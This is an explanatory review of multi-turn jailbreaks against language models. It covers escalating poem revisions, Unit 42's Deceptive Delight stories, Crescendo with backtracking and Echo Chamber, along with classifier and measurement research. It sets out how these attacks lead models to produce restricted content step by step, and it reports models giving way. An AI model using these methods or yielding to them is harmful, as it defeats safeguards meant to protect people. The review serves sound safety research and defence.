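# Whether open-ended nudging can lead an AI model past its own guardrails

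## What nudging is and what it has to get past

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to what a user types. Restricted content is any output that a model's developer forbids, whether or not it is dangerous. Every developer forbids weapons instructions, and some also forbid swearing in certain products. Guardrails are everything a developer uses to keep a model from producing restricted content, including the model's training and the systems around the model. A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model that gets it to produce restricted content despite its guardrails.

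In open-ended nudging, the user leads the model towards restricted content with messages that do not name it, for instance by asking the model to continue, expand or choose. Many jailbreaks instead disguise an explicit request, which is a message that names the restricted content and asks for it. *Guardrail Jailbreak*, a definition from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, gives an example similar to nudging, in which a series of messages gradually reframes the model's role until the model gives instructions its training should have stopped.

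Suppose a cinema chain runs an assistant for a new thriller, and the assistant must not give away the ending. One user types "Who is the murderer?" That is an explicit request, and a crude filter could catch it. Another user asks for a summary of the opening, then for more about each character, then which actor had the hardest job and why. The assistant answers that the actress playing the sister had to seem innocent for ninety minutes. This answer gives away the ending. Restricted content that a model produces without any user message having named it is volunteered content.

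### The layers a reply passes through

The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes staff debating how the model should behave and using their conclusions in training. When tests later turn up harmful outputs, they can adjust the reward models, which score replies during training, or the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A model normally has the whole conversation available when it writes a reply, but Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) argue in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that refusal training mostly shapes behaviour one turn (a user message and the model's reply) at a time.

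Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or replies and block those they score as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows this separation, since the two are the same model released under two names with different safeguards. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser ones, and only vetted users get direct access to it.

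A classifier on the request can check only the user's words, because the reply does not exist yet. A classifier on the reply alone can miss coded language, which can look innocent without the message that set up the code. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that got through an earlier Anthropic system built from one classifier of each kind. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply in context as the model writes it. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one over 226,000. At the old rate they would have found about four in the new system, so the improvement rests on very few cases, though the one attack that worked across all the test questions also took far longer to find (100 hours, against an average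 of 27).

Compute requirements and false positives (harmless requests that a guardrail blocks) limit how strict these filters can be. In the final version that Cunningham and colleagues built, a check on the model's internal activations screens all traffic using very little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the older system refused 0.38%. According to the Anthropic card, Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses as a safety margin.

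The last layer works after the user has received the reply. Reviewers check logged conversations for violations, usually with software that helps sort them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, describes one way of sorting. After each reply, the model receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because these figures are measured against another classifier, they don't count harmful conversations that both systems missed. At the same false-positive rate, reviewers would also have to check ten thousand out of every million harmless conversations. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents an open classifier for this job, which gives a score between 0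 and 1 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Each team sets its cutoff by how much its reviewers have time to read.

### What a single message leaves out

Mishra and colleagues give an exact definition of the failure that nudging exploits. Let a filter compute a risk score g for each turn from that turn alone, and block anything that reaches a threshold τ. Let G be a second score that also takes in everything said before, with its own threshold θ. A conversation shows what they call conversational risk accumulation if it breaks the policy as a whole, and

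max g(tᵢ) < τ, while max G(tᵢ | earlier turns) ≥ θ.

Every turn passes the filter, even though the transcript as a whole contains the evidence. The condition on G limits the definition to failures that a filter could have caught if it had read more. The examples include a run of narrow technical questions, each with an acceptable answer, but the answers together make up a forbidden procedure. Lowering τ is a poor remedy because the question about the hardest acting job looks like thousands of ordinary questions about films, and a filter strict enough to stop it would stop those as well.

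Some newer classifiers process the whole conversation, but that doesn't guarantee they will detect a gradual attack. Mishra and colleagues tested two of them on 972 three-message conversations, some of them gradual attacks written by people and the rest harmless. They measured how often each classifier scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. Mishra and colleagues also point out a flaw in an older test set that compares gradual attacks with direct ones. Every gradual attack in it had three user messages and every direct attack had one, so a program could have told them apart perfectly just by counting messages.

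There is evidence that scoring turn by turn is often good enough to measure how risky a chatbot is in general. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), an AI judge rated each exchange in isolation, and the averages closely tracked the ratings of full conversations. This is less reassuring about nudging, because the audit's method could not estimate how earlier context changes the meaning of a later reply, and an average can hide the few conversations where the risk depends entirely on that context.

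Developers have started to test and monitor for the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which "typically no single message reveals a user's potentially harmful intent", and describes a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations. Anthropic has added monitoring across requests for business customers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the older safeguards for customers who don't let Anthropic keep any data screened each request separately, although an attack can consist of requests that each look harmless. Finding a pattern across requests requires storing them, which the new arrangement does in cloud storage the customer controls.

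### Five forms of nudging

The simplest form of nudging is asking the model to make something it has already written longer or fuller, as in experiments with poems and stories. With a film, the user keeps asking for a more detailed plot summary until it goes past the point where it should have stopped.

A user can nudge a model by changing the subject in small steps. The conversation might move from the director's earlier films to how those ended, then to the director's habits with endings, and then to this film, with no step much larger than the one before. A user can also stay on the same subject and use social pressure to make the model more willing to answer. The user might flatter the model, claim to be a critic with a right to know, or complain that everyone else has been more helpful.

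A user can also let the model choose. If asked to describe the scene it finds most striking, the assistant may pick the final scene, even though nothing in the user's message pointed to it. The restricted content can also be part of an ordinary task, as when a user asks the assistant to tidy up a scene-by-scene running order for the projectionist, which would be incomplete without the final scene. This kind of request is difficult for any guardrail to handle because the task is legitimate and doing it well means doing all of it.

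Real attempts mix these forms, and many end with an explicit request once the model has become compliant. In the pattern that Mishra and colleagues call behavioural conditioning, the user names the restricted thing early, is refused, and then keeps reframing and escalating. So "the user never asked" is a matter of degree. A fair check is to read only the user's messages and see how early their goal becomes obvious. With the small steps it is obvious by the end, though with the running order it may never be.

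### Attack success rates and the judges behind them

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, so that its developers can fix the failures. It usually produces an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that end in restricted content. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides which attempts those are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate means little without the details behind it.

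A jailbreak's measured success rate depends partly on how many attempts it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but the rival got one reply per request, while the new method got 392 and kept the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put undisguised requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best purpose-built jailbreak in another study had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge. A long conversation is also a series of attempts. Twenty invitations to continue give a model twenty chances to fail, so comparing them with a single explicit request is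 not a fair test. OpenAI accounts for this by reporting results according to how many attempts the attacker is allowed. With n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Those tests leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only the model's own resistance.

The list of requests matters as much, because answering a supposedly harmful prompt is not always clearly a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 such prompts from a large published comparison and found one asking for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would not breach it.

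Reported success rates also depend on how success is judged. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical replies to eight automated judges taken from published work. For 520 replies from one Llama model, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's was 5.0%. One judge looked only for refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. The judge with the highest rate was counting refusals as successes because they mentioned bombs. The judges with the highest and lowest rates also disagreed about which of two models was weaker, though the human labels showed hardly any difference between the models.

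Such errors do most damage when true successes are rare. If α is the true rate, and the judge catches a share TPR of real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures, the rate a study can expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If 1% of attempts truly succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes will report a success rate of nearly 6%, and most of the successes it reports will be errors. Few studies give readers enough information to correct for this. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) refused to count a high success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear, which seems the right policy.

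### Rule-breaking, correctness and harm

Reports of successful jailbreaks often conflate three questions: whether the model broke its rule, whether its output was correct, and whether the output helped anyone do harm. The cinema assistant breaks its rule if it tries to reveal the ending, even if it makes up a murderer and gets the ending wrong. If the newspapers printed the ending last week, even a correct answer reveals only what was already public.

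Judges differ in which of these they measure. Wan and colleagues describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which some judges flagged and others treated as parody. Their own annotator counted fake news as a success only if it could plausibly cause harm, but for weapons or hacking it counted any reply that set out steps, even steps that would not work. This rule is defensible for a safety test, but it means that a "success" about weapons may be useless as instructions.

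Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate, and it is hard to check whether they are correct. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and its score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Both attacks forced the model to work with scrambled text, though, and a conversation in plain language may reduce accuracy much less. Whether an error is caught also depends on who is checking. The annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues could tell whether a piece of code would run, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

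A useful way to measure harm is by uplift, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Laboratory tests rarely measure it. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's reply, which compares its detail with another model's and not with what someone could find in a library. Anthropic also grades jailbreaks by severity, and had found no critical ones for Fable 5.1 when it was released. Someone can also cause harm without getting any single answer that breaks a rule, by collecting permitted answers to narrow questions and combining them outside the chat.

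## Asking a model to expand on what it has written

Meta described this form of nudging before outsiders published experiments on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of models that anyone can download, lists the attacks that worked for its red team. In one of them, "gradually escalating violation", the user starts with a more or less harmless request and then keeps asking for a more exaggerated version until the model's output clearly breaks the rules. According to Meta, it can be hard to bring a model back once it has started to produce such content, and the problem will become more common as models handle longer conversations. Meta bases these remarks on the red team's experience and gives no success rate.

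In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, an earlier study of a similar process, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 a one-sentence remark about a religious, national or ethnic group and asked it to make the remark more toxic. They fed each result back with the same request until Google's filter blocked the exchange or the text began to repeat. Half the runs started from a friendly remark. Of 75,960 runs, 93% produced at least one toxic rewrite, and the average run produced about five. Every request explicitly asked for toxicity, so this isn't nudging as defined here. Dutta and colleagues had also set the filter to its loosest level, which blocked only text rated very probably unsafe. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the same procedure, and Google strengthened its guardrails after hearing about the results.

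Two experiments from the autumn of 2024 came closer to nudging. The models they used are long out of date, but people still cite the experiments as evidence that asking a model for more can lead it past its guardrails.

### The poem

*A Poem Is All You Need* is a September 2024 project for an AI safety course run by BlueDot. Its author was trying out jailbreaks on the free Meta AI chatbot in WhatsApp, found a simple one, and learned only later that Meta's paper had described the general idea. In this jailbreak, the user asks for a harmless poem about an AI, soon steers it towards an AI that breaks its rules, and then asks for a series of revisions, each more intense and detailed than the last. Once the poem is so angry that swearing seems to fit, the user asks for a little profanity, misspelling the word, and then goes back to asking for further revisions.

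The author tried this on seven models, and four gave way.

| Model | Outcome | Details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT) | Gave way | Profanity; the author tried for nothing else |
| GPT-4o mini (ChatGPT) | Gave way | Profanity, sexual content and information about poisons |
| Meta AI (Llama 3.1) | Gave way | The same three kinds, though the app often deleted a reply after showing it |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Gave way | Profanity; the author tried for nothing else |
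| Claude Haiku | Did not | Refused to write the poem about rule-breaking |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Did not | Revised the poem a long way, then refused profanity |
| Gemini (free version) | Did not | Refused profanity, and had trouble revising the poem at all |

The three failures differ. Claude Haiku refused near the start, so its result doesn't show how it would have handled the escalation. Gemini added new lines instead of revising the old ones and after a while began to loop, which looks at least partly like a lack of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of a guardrail holding after a long run of revisions. But the author was unsure how to score its result because, before profanity came up, Sonnet had already written a poem the author considered questionable.

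The project is weak evidence about nudging. One person ran the conversations and judged them, and doesn't say how many attempts were made. A model's replies vary from one try to the next, so a single success or failure on each model could easily be reversed on another try. Most of the restricted content was swearing, which is among the mildest kinds. The content about poisons is more serious, but the author withheld the prompts for it and for the sexual content. That was sensible, but readers can't tell whether those results came from nudging or from something close to an explicit request.

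The misspelling is another problem, because the author found that a misspelled request could produce profanity on GPT-4o and Mixtral without any poem. The poem may therefore have contributed little to two of the four successes. The author also reports that the poem works with normal spelling and that the two tricks are stronger together, but again gives no counts. BlueDot's judges suggested testing which parts of the method were needed, and the author began doing so in an appendix. A proper test would give each model the same correctly spelled request many times, with and without the revisions before it.

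Someone who read only the user's messages could easily guess where the conversation was going. The user asks early on for a poem about rule-breaking, and the request for profanity names the restricted content without spelling out the swear words. Only the later requests, which asked for more without saying what to add, count as nudging. Once a poem contained some swearing, these requests usually added a lot more. This is the pattern Meta described, in which a model that has begun to break a rule keeps breaking it.

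Meta AI's deletions show that it had a second guardrail. The app would display a reply and then replace it with a refusal, probably because a safety classifier had checked the finished text. The author guesses that this was Llama Guard, Meta's own classifier. If so, the classifier caught content in the finished poem that the model had not refused to write. Substitute spellings sometimes prevented the deletion. The author saw no similar feature in ChatGPT.

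The author found that attempts to resume a jailbroken conversation on ChatGPT or Meta AI several hours later failed immediately. The author doesn't know why, but suggests that the model may have received a different amount of the conversation. That is plausible. A model replies to the text it receives, and a pause doesn't by itself change that text, so the cause is more likely in the service around the model, which may have dropped older messages, switched to another version of the model, or flagged the conversation. If it dropped older messages, the failure would suggest that the jailbreak depended on the accumulated text. The method was also harder to reproduce on a chatbot from the company DeepAI that took only about three prompts into account, which suggests the same dependence. These are anecdotes, however, and a few unlucky attempts could have produced the same results.

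BlueDot's judges offered another explanation, "instruction drift", in which a model gives less and less weight to its original instructions as a conversation goes on. If so, the guardrails weaken largely because the conversation is long, and a long chat about gardening might weaken them too. Meta's explanation emphasizes the content of the earlier replies. The poem experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because its conversations became longer and more extreme at the same time.

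### The story with a restricted topic in it

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger test, *Deceptive Delight*, in October 2024. In the first turn, the user asks for a story that connects a restricted topic with harmless ones, such as a wedding or a graduation. In the second, the user asks the model to elaborate on every topic in the story. In an optional third turn, the user asks for more about the restricted topic.

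Only the second message is strictly open-ended nudging. The first names the restricted topic, though it asks for a story that surrounds the topic with pleasant events, and the third singles the topic out. Deceptive Delight therefore combines disguise with elaboration, but it is still useful here because Unit 42 measured what happened at each turn.

The team wrote 40 restricted topics in six categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and dangerous activities. It prepared five versions of the attack for each topic and ran every version five times on eight models, for a total of 8,000 cases. The average attack success rate was 64.6%, compared with 5.8% when the team put the same topics to the models directly.

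Success rates varied widely around the average. According to SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers*, the most resistant model gave way in 48% of cases and the least resistant in 80.6%. Unit 42 chose not to name the models, so readers cannot check whether later versions do better. Models that answered more of the direct requests also tended to give way more often to the stories. This suggests that the method mostly made existing weaknesses worse, and that improving a model's resistance to direct requests would also give some protection against this attack.

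Unit 42 obtained all of these figures with the models' usual content filters switched off, because it wanted to test the safety training inside the models. The 65% is therefore not an estimate of how often the attack would have worked on a finished product, and the experiment doesn't show how much the filters would have stopped. Unit 42 recommends content filters as a defence, but also expects the harmless parts of a story to make the filters miss harmful content.

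Meta's figures for its classifier Llama Guard 3 give a rough idea of how much a filter can help. In English tests, checking only the requests cut violations by 76% but nearly doubled refusals of harmless prompts. Checking only the replies cut violations by 75% and raised those refusals by 25%. Checking replies matters more against nudging, because a request to elaborate contains little for a filter to detect. However, Meta didn't test stories like Unit 42's, and a restricted passage among several harmless ones may be harder to spot.

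Another language model judged each reply, scoring it from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and from 0 to 5 for quality, meaning how relevant and detailed it was on the restricted topic. An attempt counted as a success if both scores were at least 3. The quality requirement is useful because without it, a story that merely mentioned a weapon might have passed as a jailbreak. The choice of cutoff greatly affects the results, and Unit 42's own analysis shows a much lower success rate when both scores have to be 5. To justify using a model as the judge, the team relied on other researchers' work, including a study in which one such judge agreed with the correct labels 90.7% of the time.

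A lenient judge could explain much of the 5.8%, but not a gap of almost 59 percentage points. Unit 42 also averaged its five repeats instead of taking the best one. However, three turns still give a model more chances to fail than a single request does.

### What each further turn added

The success rate was usually highest at the third turn. Between the second and third turns, the average harmfulness score rose by 21% and the quality score by 33%, so asking for more made the restricted part more specific as well as making the story longer. At the fourth turn, the success rate declined, and both scores stayed roughly level or, for some models, fell slightly.

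Unit 42 believes the decline happens because the conversation by then contains a good deal of restricted text, which is more likely to activate the model's safety training. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's remark about the difficulty of recovering, but both effects may be real. Restricted text gives the model something to continue, and it also makes the subject easier to recognise. The first effect seems to have been stronger for swearing in a poem, while the second began to offset it after three turns on Unit 42's topics, many of which were much more serious.

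The company's explanation for the method as a whole is less convincing. It compares a model to a person with a limited attention span, who concentrates on the pleasant parts of a text and overlooks the rest. If distraction were the main cause, adding harmless topics should raise the success rate. The rate was 63.7% with one harmless topic, 68.6% with two and 60.5% with three, and Unit 42 says the differences are not significant. A test with the restricted topic alone in a story would have shown whether the harmless topics were needed. The request for a story may be the main reason the method worked, because it made the restricted topic part of a legitimate task that the second message then asked the model to finish.

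Violence had the highest success rate on most models, and sexual content and hate had much lower ones. Unit 42 warns that these differences may reflect the topics its staff wrote and how severely the judge scored each category.

### Why a request to elaborate is hard to refuse

A request for more detail has almost no content of its own. Its meaning depends on the model's previous reply, which the guardrails have already allowed. To refuse, the model would have to treat a slightly stronger version of that reply as unacceptable, and nothing in the user's message shows where it should stop. Most such requests are also innocent, and the poem project's author worried that training a model to resist incremental changes might make it less capable.

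There is some evidence that a first lapse makes others likely. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used existing jailbreaks to get harmful answers out of 15 models from 2023 and 2024, then asked follow-up questions generic enough to suit any answer of the same type, such as any set of instructions. On average, the models gave another harmful answer to between 53% and 65% of the follow-ups, depending on the initial jailbreak. Claude 3 Sonnet did so for only 10% to 18%, which shows that a first harmful answer does not necessarily lead to more.

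Yang and colleagues asked the follow-ups only where the first attack had succeeded, so those percentages come from conversations in which the model had already proved vulnerable. The jailbreak that produced the first answer also stayed in the conversation and may have kept working. The study therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the model's own earlier answer.

A more recent experiment comes closer to identifying the cause. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice and then asked it questions, many of them on unrelated subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and a judge scored it as strongly at odds with good conduct. When the advice appeared as a log of an assistant's earlier answers, 3.9% of the new answers were misaligned. Adding an instruction to continue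 in the same style raised the figure to 52.3%.

This fits the idea that asking a model to continue has a strong effect, but also shows that authorship is only part of the explanation. On Gemini, the same instruction raised the figure from 0% to 68% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, with no suggestion that an assistant had written it. The invitation to continue therefore mattered more there than whose text it was. Grok 4.1, by contrast, tended to continue an assistant's earlier answers but largely resisted continuing the same text when it came from an external tool. In several other models, the way Liu and colleagues presented the advice made no difference.

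The link to nudging is indirect, because Liu and colleagues measured a general change in attitude, not whether the model produced restricted content. They also instructed the model to keep the attitude and decision rule of the earlier text, which is a stronger demand than a request for more detail. Still, the 3.9% suggests that bad text in a conversation is not enough on its own to make a model follow it. On this evidence, much depends on whether the user asks the model to treat that text as a pattern to follow, and asking it to elaborate is a similar request.

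The same problem can develop more slowly in longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user persisted after models refused harmful requests. Safe replies became less common from around the third or fourth step, then declined more gradually in conversations that ran to a depth of 101. The paper suggests that a model's earlier concessions may make further ones more likely, even when later messages are less openly hostile. It also cautions that the accumulated conversation may not be the only cause, because a message that a classifier rates as safe can still serve a harmful aim indirectly.

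### Repeats on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either 2024 experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 and published success rates, and the poem experiment seems not to have been repeated in any form. A later study with a similar name is easy to mistake for a repeat. The security writer Schneier quotes its abstract in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*. The abstract reports tests on 25 models, with success rates above 90% for some providers. The researchers rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent each in a single message, so the model had no poem to revise and the requests did not escalate.

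Two repeat tests of Deceptive Delight gave no usable figures. In January 2025 Unit 42 tried it on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, along with Crescendo, a method that approaches a forbidden subject in small steps. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* says that Deceptive Delight worked in several scenarios and produced, among other things, a fairly rudimentary script for running commands on other people's computers. The article reports high bypass rates but gives no figures. The team tested a distilled model, a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one, and assumed without testing that DeepSeek's own website would respond the same way.

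The second repeat is even weaker evidence. Keysight's *Camouflage & Distraction* (2025) reports that the attack worked on xAI's model Grok but doesn't give the number of attempts. Keysight sells network-testing equipment, and the article announces that one of the company's products now includes the attack.

The 65% figure from 2024 is a poor guide to any current model. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, from May 2026, reports success rates from 8% to 88% for other multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models.

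## Moving towards a forbidden subject in small steps

A user can move the conversation towards a restricted subject in small steps instead of asking for more of the same text. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all then at Microsoft, named this approach Crescendo and measured how often it worked.

### Crescendo in 2024

A Crescendo conversation starts with a general question about a subject close to the restricted one, such as its history. The model's answer supplies names and details. The user asks about one of them, then does the same with the next answer. Because each message can refer back to the model's text with a word like "it", the user rarely has to name the restricted content. For example, if the cinema assistant says that the director's films tend to end in a betrayal, the user can ask which character that applies to in the new film.

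If the model refuses, the user deletes the refused message and tries different wording. Russinovich and colleagues call this backtracking, and it removes the refusal from the conversation so that it does not affect the model's next reply. Russinovich and colleagues compare the gradual approach to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

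The team first ran the conversations by hand, on ten tasks and seven systems, with up to four attempts per task. The systems included ChatGPT with GPT-4, two versions of Gemini and two of Claude. Crescendo succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system, although in two of them a filter on the Gemini service caught the output. The tasks included a recipe for an illegal drug, but also a rant full of swearing and a blog post about a politician's cognitive decline, so several of the successes broke a rule without putting anyone in danger.

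The team then automated the method. GPT-4 wrote each message after processing the target model's last reply, in runs of up to ten rounds, and could withdraw as many as ten refused messages. GPT-4 also judged the results. It sometimes found that a reply had completed the task but did not mark it as a success because the content broke safety rules, so the team added a second GPT-4 judge to check the first one's reasoning.

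On 50 harmful requests, Crescendo succeeded in an average of 56.2% of runs against GPT-4, while four earlier methods succeeded in 22% to 40%. Against Gemini Pro, Crescendo's rate was 82.6%, and the earlier methods' rates were 24% to 42.4%. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 29–61% on GPT-4, which is the gap as a share of Crescendo's own rate. In percentage points, the gap was 16 to 34.

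These results are for models from early 2024. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) later ran Crescendo and four other multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. Crescendo succeeded on 74.2% of the requests against GPT-4o and 24.1% against GPT-5.

### Echo Chamber on the models of 2025

*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on newer models. Three of the four authors work at NeuralTrust, an AI security company. An Echo Chamber conversation opens with harmless-looking words that only hint at the subject, and the attacker relies on the model to introduce the restricted idea. The attacker then refers to the parts of the model's answer that came closest to the goal and asks the model to expand on them.

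The team automated the Echo Chamber attack and ran it on four GPT models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano) and three Gemini models (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro). They used 12 requests, three in each of four categories, and every model refused all 12 when asked directly. For comparison, they also ran Crescendo and DAN, a well-known single-message jailbreak. Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time, Crescendo 28.6% and DAN 9.5%.

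| Type of request | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and terrorism | 55.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Hacking | 50.0% | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| Fraud and manipulation | 50.0% | 66.7% | 14.3% |
| Misinformation | 25.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

The percentages are consistent with one scored conversation per request on each model, with 36 successes in 80 for Echo Chamber and 24 in 84 for Crescendo. If so, each cell in the table rests on only about 20 conversations. The results for single models are even less certain. On GPT-4.1, for example, Echo Chamber's 50.0% would be six successes and Crescendo's 16.7% would be two.

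Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was also one of the seven targets. The team reviewed the best-performing attacks by hand, which could catch false successes among them but not successes the judge had missed. Echo Chamber also asks the model for several different answers at once and continues from the most useful one. Having more text to choose from may explain some of its lead over Crescendo.

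Multi-turn attacks still work on some models from 2026. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) used X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the conversation. Within five turns, X-Teaming succeeded on 13.8% of 159 harmful requests against GPT-5.6 Luna and on 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### How earlier turns change the next reply

Zhang and colleagues write a model's reply in turn t as

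rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

where M is the model, qₜ is the user's new message and Hₜ₋₁ contains every earlier message and reply. The same message can therefore get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another.

Russinovich and colleagues measured this effect on Llama 2 70B, an open model whose word probabilities they could read. They used a three-message conversation that moves from a general historical question to a paragraph containing one swear word, which the last message calls only "it". Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I" and an acceptance with "Sure", so the team used the probabilities of those two words to estimate how likely the model was to comply.

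The last message had a 99.9% chance of success with both earlier turns in place, and a 17.3% chance without the opening turn. When the team kept both turns but named the swear word in the last message instead of writing "it", the chance fell below 1%. Because only that wording changed, this is unusually direct evidence that leaving restricted content unnamed can matter in itself. But it comes from one conversation about swearing with a model from 2023, and a reply that begins with "Sure" may still not contain what the user wanted.

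In a follow-up, the team shortened the model's last reply before the final request to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The chance of success generally rose with each sentence, except where a sentence noted that the word was controversial. When the team removed the most influential sentence, the chance still reached 100%. The effect seems to come from the accumulated text, so a filter that looks for a single phrase would probably miss it.

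Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a model gives particular weight to text it wrote itself. A later Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on this. The researchers copied whole Crescendo conversations, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The model generally still gave the restricted answer, and measurements of its internal state were nearly the same. When they hid the model's earlier replies from it, the measurements changed noticeably in some conversations and very little in others. The content of the text therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found for Gemini.

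If so, the back-and-forth may mainly be a way to produce the right text. *M2S* (2025) supports this on a larger scale. It converted conversations from human red-teamers into single structured prompts, which succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. However, people still had to hold those conversations before they could be converted.

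*David vs. Goliath* (2026) found that an attacker can sometimes get past an AI agent's guardrails without a conversation. The attacker was another model, which learned by trial and error. On the hardest tasks, its success rate peaked at 77.4% with three turns and at 73.1% with one turn and a larger allowance of text. It settled on short prompts in both settings and used little of the larger allowance. Unlike an ordinary user, it had a long training period in which to find effective wording.

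### Whether a gradual conversation looks harmless inside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues also proposed a reason the accumulated text has this effect. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, 4,096 in the models they studied. Tokens from harmful and harmless answers tend to produce different patterns in these numbers. If a gradual conversation makes a harmful answer produce the harmless pattern, a guardrail that depends on the difference may not respond.

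The team compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with ordinary safety training and one that also had "circuit breakers", additional training that alters the model's internal representations of harmful content so that the model can't continue producing it. For each version, they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses these representations to label each token harmful or harmless. They trained it on answers to single requests, and it was more than 99% accurate on unseen examples of the same kind.

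They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how many turns the model received before the final answer, keeping the answer identical. In four of the five, the share of the answer that the probe labelled harmful fell sharply when they added one earlier turn, and it tended to fall further as they added more. The share rose substantially when they replaced the conversation with an explicit request. They argue that because no message in the conversation is openly harmful, the model's internal state stays close to its state for harmless text, even when the answer is harmful.

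Five conversations is a small sample, and the probe was trained only on single requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have picked up some other difference between its training examples and a Crescendo conversation. Running it on conversations of the same length that are openly harmful from the start would help test this. If the probe also labelled those answers harmless, it would be responding to the format rather than the gradual approach.

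### Safety training built on single requests

Another possible explanation is that refusal training focuses on single turns, as Mishra and colleagues described. The circuit-breaker model is a good test of this because its additional training used single-turn examples. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, earlier tests had found that circuit breakers reduced the success of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the version without circuit breakers. Both Crescendo figures are rough because the automated judge did not always agree with the team about what counted as a success, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 3.8% and 54.2%.

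*M2S* describes a similar contrast in other research, where human multi-turn jailbreaks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had limited automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. That comparison changes both the attacker and the number of turns, so the gap may exist because a skilled person is a better attacker than a program.

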